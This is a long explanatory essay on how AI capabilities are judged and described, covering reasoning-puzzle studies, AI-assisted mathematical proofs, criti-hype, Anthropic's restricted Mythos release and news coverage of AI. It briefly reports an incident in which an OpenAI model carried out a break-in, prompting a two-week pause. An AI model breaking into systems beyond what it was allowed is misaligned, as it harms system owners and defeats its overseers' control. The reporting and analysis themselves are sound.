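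The theory came from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. By studying the messages, it learns to imitate one of the two people convincingly. Then a bear attacks the other person, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus has never connected the words with bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies.

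Later models give sensible advice about the bear. Kenneth Li and colleagues gave a more interesting reply to Bender and Koller in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They found that the model had an internal record of which pieces stood where. When they altered that record, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. So a system trained only on sequences can build a representation of the situation behind them. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that the moves fully determine an Othello position, whereas no amount of text fully determines what a bear is.

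By late 2026 the "stochastic parrot" metaphor is a very poor guide to what language models can do. The models now learn from images and from practice on problems with checkable answers, as well as from text. But Bender's claim was about meaning. Because she and Inie don't accept performance as evidence of intelligence, no success can refute the claim, and nobody can use it to predict what AI will fail at next.

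### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.

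Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero beyond some level of difficulty. More strangely, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles approached that level, although they were well below their output limit, and giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked in a headline whether this was "a knockout blow for LLMs".

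*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the best-known rebuttal to Apple's study, began as a joke by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as his co-author. It objected that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen later said that the text contained mistakes, but it was right that Apple's study had marked models as failing on river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve.

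Output limits explain less. If a move takes about ten tokens, the models' 64,000-token limit allows about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. But when the river crossings were solvable, the models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers.

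A small, constant error rate would also look like a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake spoils the answer. Its chance of solving the puzzle is 88% with seven disks (127 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves) and under 2% with 12. The model plans just as well on the larger puzzle but has more chances to make a mistake. This can't explain the study's most interesting result, that models thought less as the puzzles got harder.

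If slips are the problem, checking should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave each move of a 20-disk tower to fresh copies of a small language model, told the copies which strategy to follow, and let them vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Apple's models didn't have this help, so the result doesn't show that one model could manage alone, but it does show that a reliable solver for long problems can be built out of language models. Apple's finding still holds for a model working alone without checks, which will fail somewhere on a long enough chain of exact steps. That is useful to know before leaving an AI agent unattended, but it is far from a decisive case against language models.

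### A Millennium Prize problem

LEAP's panellists also forecast whether AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem, which many of them thought current AI couldn't do. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. In the 2025 survey, the median expert saw a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2040 ranged from 30% to 81%.

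Respondents with low forecasts often claimed that AI had a particular limitation. One expert wrote that the current generation of AI didn't seem able "to do this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Others thought it would take "entirely new architectures". Some cited the prize's rule that at least two years must pass between publication and an award, although LEAP had asked about solutions, not awards. Respondents with high forecasts pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and noted that proofs can be checked.

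On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Claude had raised the share of these points known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, and the November proof covered all of them.

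Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the proof was correct and that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) prints their statement and describes the independent checking programs they used. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics that he hadn't mastered. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

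The proof came 14 months after LEAP's survey closed. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the proof alone doesn't show that the median expert was careless. The two solved problems also hardly count as separate surprises, because the same progress in AI lay behind both. But the most confident quarter of experts had given 50% or more by 2030 and the least confident quarter 10% or less, so the outcome was at least five times as likely under the confident group's forecasts. Specialists were no less surprised. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Jonathan Keating of Oxford was astonished when an OpenAI model proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and he told Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude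 more shocking".

Claude is a large language model, so the panellists who thought this would take an entirely new architecture were wrong. The claim that AI lacks creativity is also harder to defend now. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, listed a "low capacity for original insights" among the limitations of AI as of September 2025. That may have been right at the time, but the claim now needs to specify which systems and which kind of insight it covers. It is still unclear how much new mathematics the proof contains, since no human yet fully understands it.

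### Moving goalposts and old failures

People often decide that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described this in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), and it later became known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. AI can never succeed under that definition, because each task stops counting as intelligence when a machine does it.

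Sometimes, though, people are right to change their minds. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, and it could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires, and it would have been silly to insist that Deep Blue was generally intelligent because he had once named chess as the test.

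Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named "in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A sceptic can fairly reply that proving theorems may turn out, like chess, to be a narrower skill than it looked. But the sceptic should then name another task that does require general ability before a machine has done it, because otherwise no result could count against the sceptic's view.

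Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, described a related habit in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) among researchers eager to combat hype, who cite the failures of old systems as though they applied to current ones. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Other researchers kept citing the result as a fact about language technology after much better models had appeared. Bowman warned that critics who do this will lose credibility when people try the systems themselves, and that society will prepare badly for systems that work better than people have been told.

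His warning applies to GPT-5's zero for long-term memory. The score describes a model from August 2025, and anyone who quotes it as a fact about the models of December 2026 is guessing. Enthusiasts make a similar mistake when they credit a product with what an internal model has done. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and the public version may not have been able to do the same.

### Learning on the job

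Sceptics do best with limitations that don't depend on a single example. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to change the world eventually, describes one in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). He compares working with language models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom has to leave at the first mistake. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, tries to play from the teacher's notes on what went wrong, but no set of notes would be good enough. An employee becomes valuable over several months of noticing mistakes and learning how the office works, while a model starts each session with the same training and whatever notes somebody has given it.

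The usual reply is that the notes models work from are getting better. LEAP's more optimistic respondents mentioned databases that a model can search and agents that keep a record of their work. These tools certainly help a model remember facts, but people disagree about whether they can also give it a skill, and no test that everyone accepts has settled the question.

The tests that get the most attention tend not to measure learning on the job. METR's time horizons, for example, compare a model with newcomers to a task, so they leave out what a person gains from experience. A model that matches a newcomer on every task could still be far behind someone with a year's experience, and the time horizons wouldn't show it.

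Language models also need far more data to learn than people do. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a child also learns by looking and touching and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Once trained, a model can also pick up a new format from two or three examples. But where nobody can supply data on that scale, as in robotics or the private routines of a small firm, the difference may matter for a long time.

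Reliability was also still a limitation in the autumn of the Riemann proof. OpenAI's agents couldn't complete most of the company's longer research tasks without help, and neither of the two top models on Epoch AI's index met its standard for an employee. Neither result shows that a lack of continual learning is to blame, but together they show that an AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis while closely related models remain unreliable at office work, which is roughly what sceptics had predicted.

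A company can partly work around the problem by training a new model every few months on what the last one got wrong. This passes on lessons that many customers share, but not the habits of one office. Patel predicted when the limitation would end, giving even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

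## Why companies and experts stress some powers and dangers

Nearly everyone quoted so far on what AI can or can't do builds, sells, studies or writes about it for a living. Their work gives them reasons to mention some powers and failings and leave out others. Some of those reasons involve a lot of money, but others are ordinary, such as having to explain their job to relatives.

### How professionals choose their terms

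Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with 44 people who work in AI, mostly managers, data scientists, researchers and software engineers. They held the interviews in mid-2021 and again in mid-2023, after ChatGPT had made the field famous. To decide what to ask about, they used a program to group words that were used in similar ways in newspaper articles and posts from verified Twitter accounts. The final collection had 371,312 articles and 1.39 million posts. One group of words included "singularity", "utopia" and "wipe out", and another included brands of robot vacuum cleaner.

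The interviews suggest that people adopt a way of talking about AI because it helps them with a difficulty, and Anthis and colleagues describe four. The first is the pace of change. Marco, who worked on AI policy, had trouble "thinking beyond the weekend". The second is explaining AI to other people. Meera told her family that she sold data, and Deepak told his that he did something like software engineering, because several of his uncles did that and he also spent all day on a laptop. The third is deciding who is responsible when AI does harm. Several participants said that a system is only as biased as its data, which blames data the developer may not have made. Manish, a developer, thought this was an excuse. The fourth is making trade-offs, such as between privacy and personalisation. Some participants denied that there were any, and one argued that nobody would buy an unethical model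 anyway.

The participants also disagreed among themselves about method (whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from ever more data and computing power), mind (whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker) and morality (whether to slow AI development down or speed it up). A person's side in these debates affects which capabilities they mention. Mark, whose company worked on emotional AI, called chatbots without empathy "garbage". Someone who sees a chatbot as a tool would be unlikely to think of that failing. Participants who discussed morality tended to bring up either benefits or risks, but not both.

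All the participants spoke English and had signed up for AI events on LinkedIn, and a single researcher coded every transcript. The study also didn't measure whether this talk affects how AI develops. But it is evidence that money isn't the only reason people choose their words about AI, because Meera had nothing to sell to her family.

### Stories that experts find missing

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars who study AI and its future. The scholars thought the usual stories were too extreme, whether hopeful ones in which AI solves the world's problems or works like magic, or frightening ones in which it takes over from humanity or threatens people's jobs and safety. They saw a lack of stories about gardening, cleaning, care for the elderly, bird migration, dating and meditation, as well as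 about racism and inequality. Chubb and colleagues say this is partly because everyday stories are less sensational and so bring in less attention and advertising revenue.

Nobody counted the stories, though, and the interviewers asked the scholars which ones were missing, a question that invites people to think of some. Everyday AI did get coverage. The topics that Anthis and colleagues found in newspapers and on Twitter between 2018 and 2024 include vacuum cleaners, smart speakers, knee replacements and companions for older people. The scholars may have been missing stories about what people want from these products, rather than announcements that they were on sale.

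### Criti-hype

The scholars blamed the extreme stories on the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies. Companies have an obvious reason to spread the hopeful stories, but the frightening ones are harder to explain, because few industries promote a product by warning that it might cause human extinction.

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology's power and adds only that this power is dangerous. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's investors hear that the company has become extraordinarily good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public about this power is repeating the sales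 pitch. Vice later applied the idea to predictions that AI will wipe out humanity.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Boston College media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies need to be selling the most powerful technologies, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. In his view, the companies' own warnings can therefore be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not", though he doesn't say they are insincere.

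Anthis and colleagues describe how a warning can become an unintended advertisement. Someone may warn that superintelligence is coming, so governments need to regulate it strictly, but listeners remember only that it is coming, and some of them invest in it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, played a critical role in the decision to start the company.

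However, Serazio's own research suggests that fear has a limited audience. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show people letting AI organise book clubs and write fan letters. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would probably use more of it in their advertisements, so its audience is more likely to be investors.

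The charge of criti-hype also holds only if the seller's claim is false or inflated. If Meta can control minds, a critic who says so is giving a useful warning rather than spreading an advertisement. Most definitions of hype also require the claim to be false or inflated. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), for example, quotes a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance".

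Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), at the University of Michigan, reject this standard in *Deconstructing AI Hype*. They argue that hype is politically harmful, whether or not it describes AI correctly, because it helps the industry gather money and power, spreads AI into more areas of life, and leaves the public with little say. They therefore recommend undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and organising to pursue other paths for AI, rather than teaching people how AI works.

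Their argument belongs to a young field called hype studies, which grew out of a 2024 conference session. In Hendrix's *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (2026), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, one of the field's founders, says that few people have the standing and platforms to create hype, but many more benefit from it, including journalists, politicians and research centres. Researchers can also start hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) traces many exaggerated claims to the people who develop AI, and describes how the media and funding agencies then repeat the claims and reward more of them.

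Asking who gains from a claim about AI is worthwhile, because even a true claim can shift power. But someone who runs a hospital's network needs to know whether an AI can break into it, and they can't learn that from the claim's political effects. A campaign to discredit people who spread hype, whether or not their claims are accurate, would also discredit true warnings.

### The restricted release of Mythos

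On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws first. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations. Once the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

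Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of its Mythos model fear-based marketing. In a podcast interview reported by HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared the company to someone who announces that they have built a bomb and are about to drop it, then offers selected customers a shelter for $100 million. The comparison was a little unfair, because Anthropic was giving away $100 million worth of usage. But free usage is a common way to win customers, and it costs the company less than the list price.

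On April 30 Altman said that OpenAI would release its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to "critical cyber defenders", who had to apply with their credentials. TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* (2026) treated this as a reversal. It was less of a reversal than the headline suggests, because Altman had said in the interview that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release. The restriction also doesn't prove that the model was dangerous. OpenAI may have judged that it was, or may have noticed how much attention a restricted release brings.

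The flaws themselves are better evidence. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have since patched both. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic publishes the full text, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the company didn't write it afterwards.

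The flaws were real, but Green's question has a separate answer. Both companies were selling their best hacking models while choosing who could have them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

### Timing and cost

Critics mean different things when they call AI companies' warnings about danger marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions: that danger makes the product sound impressive, that it distracts from harms AI is already doing, and that it leads to rules which keep smaller competitors out. All three imply that companies give up little by issuing warnings, and that the warnings come mainly from people who gain by them. If the companies are sincere, we would expect them to sometimes give up money or a lead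 over their rivals, and to ask for the same rules in private as in public. We would also expect people with no stake to be worried, and some of the dangers to turn out to be real.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, makes the fullest case that AI companies' warnings are marketing. It finds that every warning from Anthropic in 2026 came close to a product launch or a step towards selling shares. In June, a co-founder's essay on AI that builds itself appeared three days after the company filed confidentially to go public. In September, an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came 10 days before a new model. His second essay, on November 30, came 11 days after the shares began trading.

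This timing fits the marketing account, but it could also be coincidence, because Anthropic has launches and filings so often. Between June 1 and November 30 it filed for its listing twice, first confidentially and then publicly, released models in June, September and November, and began trading. Of the 183 days in that period, 90 fall within 11 days of one of those six events. A warning on a randomly chosen day would therefore have about a 49% chance of falling that close to one, and three such warnings would all do so about 12% of the time. Counting Anthropic's other releases would raise both figures.

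Costly acts are more informative. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. But as Tech Trenches acknowledges, index funds had to buy the stock then because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding it. Investors also already knew about the delay, which Anthropic had disclosed on October 26 among the business risks in its prospectus. So the rise doesn't show whether investors saw the delay as a cost or as an advertisement.

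Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and only the company decides when its security is good enough to start. Tech Trenches believes the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also points out that the models Anthropic needed to sell that quarter came out before the listing. On this evidence, Anthropic's sacrifice is real but modest, and outsiders can't check how large it is.

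Anthropic may have lost more by holding back finished models. It kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei said this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the company had also delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it would have appeared before ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and made OpenAI a household name. The estimates come from Amodei, and nobody could have known how valuable those months would be. But a company that cared only about sales probably wouldn't have waited.

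OpenAI's two-week pause in August is weaker evidence of motive because it followed a break-in by one of OpenAI's models, and any company might stop work after that. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic asked for weaker regulation in private than in public. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the threat was immediate and involved losses above $1 billion or over 50 deaths and serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for a government agency with the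 power to block models and said that states should be free to go further. Anthropic may have drafted what it thought Congress would pass, and it soon promised to change the wording on state laws. Still, if sincere concern had been its only motive, it would probably have asked for more in private.

Anthropic's record is mixed, as one would expect from people who are worried about AI and also have a business to run. The blogger thezvi, who is more worried about AI than Anthropic is, reached a similar view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

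### Warnings from people with less to sell

Many people who gain nothing from AI sales give the same warnings. Alexander cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, who he says were mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher, though the answers may depend on how the question was worded.

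Others gave up money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026, probably gave up millions. People who leave may gain attention, and some have founded organisations that depend on donations from worried people, but anyone interested mainly in money would do better to stay.

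Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, so it's very unlikely that he invented the danger to sell Claude. Sales may still influence which dangers he stresses now, and when. Employees of AI companies who have a stake have asked for limits too. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), more than 1,100 of them signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. Critics replied that the companies could stop the work themselves. This is a fair criticism of the executives who signed, but most employees can't stop anything, and a company that slows down alone may only fall behind.

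### Whether the warnings came true

In April Anthropic predicted that hacking abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread. On June 22, less than 11 weeks later, OpenAI updated its own security model. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was right about the speed, but its greater fear was that careless or hostile groups would get such models. OpenAI isn't an example of that, since it also restricts access. The break-in that led to OpenAI's August pause is closer to what Anthropic feared, because it showed that a model could do damage without a hostile owner.

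Some warnings have held up less well. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model developed by a research team that Amodei led, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. But GPT-2 wrote rather clumsy text, and few would now call it dangerous.

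The warnings haven't made AI popular either. Serazio calls it "deeply unpopular", and polls broadly support this. In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that Altman then asked people to tone down the debate. He thought talk of catastrophe, including Anthropic's, hadn't helped. The public also has other reasons to dislike AI, such as data centres and lost jobs, so the warnings may not be the main cause. But if the companies meant to win over the public, they would probably have changed the message. Instead, on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence.

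Investors have been more forgiving than the public. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record two months after Amodei first called for a slowdown. So public disapproval is evidence that the warnings aren't meant to win over ordinary customers, but they could still be meant for investors.

### The sceptics' own incentives

People who dismiss the warnings have interests too. Altman was running a competitor when he called the Mythos release marketing. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and isn't worried about extinction, runs a $3 billion AI company. A financial stake would discredit LeCun's reassurance as much as Amodei's alarm.

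Academic critics have careers and research programmes to protect. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", complained in 2024 that scholars who publicly condemn the harms of technology often prefer to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, over products that are already hurting someone. A new technology presumably attracts more grants and readers than an old one, so these critics benefit from some of the same excitement as the companies. Scholars who study hype also depend on it for their subject. As with the companies, these incentives don't make the critics' findings wrong.

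Calling a claim a "marketing ploy" lets people dismiss it without testing it. Anthis and colleagues point out that people find the phrase persuasive after scandals such as the one at Theranos, which exaggerated what its blood tests could do. One of their participants, Sergio, used it in 2023 to reject the idea of AI as a coworker.

Sceptics can also show sincerity by taking a risk, such as saying in advance what would change their minds or telling their audience something it doesn't want to hear. AI companies are unpopular, so a critic risks little by attacking them and more by conceding a point to them. Tech Trenches concedes several points. Its author admits that nobody can prove Anthropic timed its warnings, and that index funds may explain the rise in the company's shares. In June the author had dismissed Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did too as "a pledge that never has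 to be kept". In November the author acknowledged that the new delay no longer depended on rivals, and objected instead that Anthropic would decide when it ended.

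## How news and social media pick what the public hears

Companies, researchers and critics make far more claims about AI than anyone could read. Most people hear only the ones that journalists report or social media feeds show them.

### From announcement to story

A typical AI story starts with an announcement, such as a new model or study. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says that editors want whatever is newest and that even a day's delay can hurt a story. She also says announcements arrive too quickly for reporters to look closely at any one of them. They can quote the company and perhaps call an expert, but they have no time to test the product.

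Porto thinks the biggest gap is follow-up. Reporters seldom return to ask whether a product worked, whether people adopted it or whether it solved a problem. Those answers take months, and by then reporters have something newer to cover. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute adds that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without much scrutiny, and that they focus on big releases while underestimating the effects AI already has.

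In 2023, Simon described a "hype cycle" in which wild expectations come first, coverage then splits into utopian and dystopian stories, and more careful reporting appears after some months. But Anthropic alone released models in June, September and November 2026, so reporters are already writing about the next model by the time they are ready to report carefully on the last one.

Reporters also copy each other. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, says that journalists see a subject all over their own social media feeds and conclude that everyone is talking about it. He wants them to focus on what AI can do now rather than on hypotheticals. This is good advice for covering a product launch, but it would have been a poor guide in April 2026, when Anthropic predicted that other models would soon match Mythos at hacking, because one did within 11 weeks.

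These are experienced people's impressions, and none includes a count. Someone could easily make one by listing the AI launches that news outlets covered in a year and checking how many the same outlets revisited six months later.

### Caution in four regions

Researchers have counted other features of news coverage, mostly by having language models read articles in bulk. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the morals of news stories, using 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. AI was a central topic in 8,924 of the articles, and the other 4,000 were included for comparison. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each stated the moral of every story in one sentence and reduced it to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included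 any of 13 words, such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability".

North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. Their keywords were more often "greed", "exploitation" and "skepticism", and less often "prosperity" and "cooperation".

Piper and Pearman argue that most of this gap in cautionary morals comes from a general habit of negativity in North American news. A North American story about AI had an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But the chance was even higher, 40.8%, for the North American comparison articles. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the stories were, the gap shrank to 5 points.

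The gap is better established than this explanation. The sentiment prompts in the paper's appendix are about how the story represents AI, not how gloomy the story is overall. A story that warns about AI would get both a negative rating and a cautionary moral for the same reason, so adjusting for the rating would remove some of the concern that Piper and Pearman wanted to isolate. The appendix lists no other sentiment prompt, so the meaning of the comparison articles' ratings is also unclear.

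The remaining 5 points come from China and India. After the adjustment, North America and the Middle East did not clearly differ. Only two outlets represent China, the South China Morning Post and the state-owned China Daily, so the result is weak evidence of what people there read in Chinese.

### Different countries, different dangers

Allaham and colleagues studied which AI harms the news covers. They gathered 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to find the harms in them and sort those harms into seven categories. Of the 20,935 articles that described an effect of AI, 12,385 (59%) described at least one harmful effect. The table gives the share of these articles that mentioned each of three categories, and an article can count in more than one.

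| Country | Economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The category that includes relying too much on AI and losing the ability to decide for oneself received the least coverage in all six countries. It appeared in about 9% of articles. Overreliance can rarely be tied to a particular day, so it is a poor fit for newsrooms that base their stories on announcements.

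Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets. Surprisingly, right-wing outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often (36.1% against 24.9%). Left-wing outlets more often covered economic and environmental harm (36.7% against 25.7%).

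Right-wing and left-wing outlets were worried about different things, though a risk assessor who looked only at the category totals would think their worries were the same. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her because of a facial recognition error.

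When writing about AI safety, left-wing outlets tended to describe a limitation, such as crude guardrails that users can easily break, while right-wing outlets tended to describe a future capability, such as AI that could wipe out humanity. Allaham and colleagues give these as illustrations and didn't count how often each appeared. The right-wing outlets also supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

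### Health advice on five channels

Many people hear about AI from other users rather than journalists. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21,773 items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, drawn from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

Bad information, including invented answers, bias and deepfakes, was the most commonly mentioned risk. It came up in 78.9% of news articles, 76.1% of YouTube videos and 56.8% of press releases, and less often on TikTok and Reddit. Using chatbots for therapy came up most often on those two platforms, in 26.5% of TikTok videos and 30.7% of Reddit posts. But only 3.3% of the TikTok videos and 6.2% of the Reddit posts mentioned risks to the human side of care, such as weaker relationships between patients and the people who look after them.

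The tone was mostly positive and became more so over the two years, although news articles were neutral on average. Few items explained that a language model generates its answers instead of looking them up. This explanation appeared in 31% of YouTube videos but in less than 3% of the items on any other channel.

Length probably accounts for some of the difference in risk mentions. The median news article had 898 words, about four times as many as the median TikTok video, which had 228. If every 228 words had a 20% chance of mentioning a risk, 20% of the videos and 59% of the articles (1 − 0.8^4) would mention one, even if reporters were no more careful than TikTok users. YouTube fits this explanation, since its videos were by far the longest and mentioned risks about as often as the news did. Whatever the reason, someone who watches one short video will probably not hear about the risks.

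### What automated coding can show

No team of researchers could read 20,000 articles closely, and a program applies the same instructions to all of them, but the results depend on the program. In Piper and Pearman's data, the odds that an article was labeled as having a cautionary moral were about twice as high with Gemini as with GPT-4o. That difference is about as large as the one between North America and India. The comparison between regions is still valid, because both models processed every article and the regional gap appeared with each. But the overall share of AI stories labeled cautionary varies too much between models to be quoted as a reliable figure.

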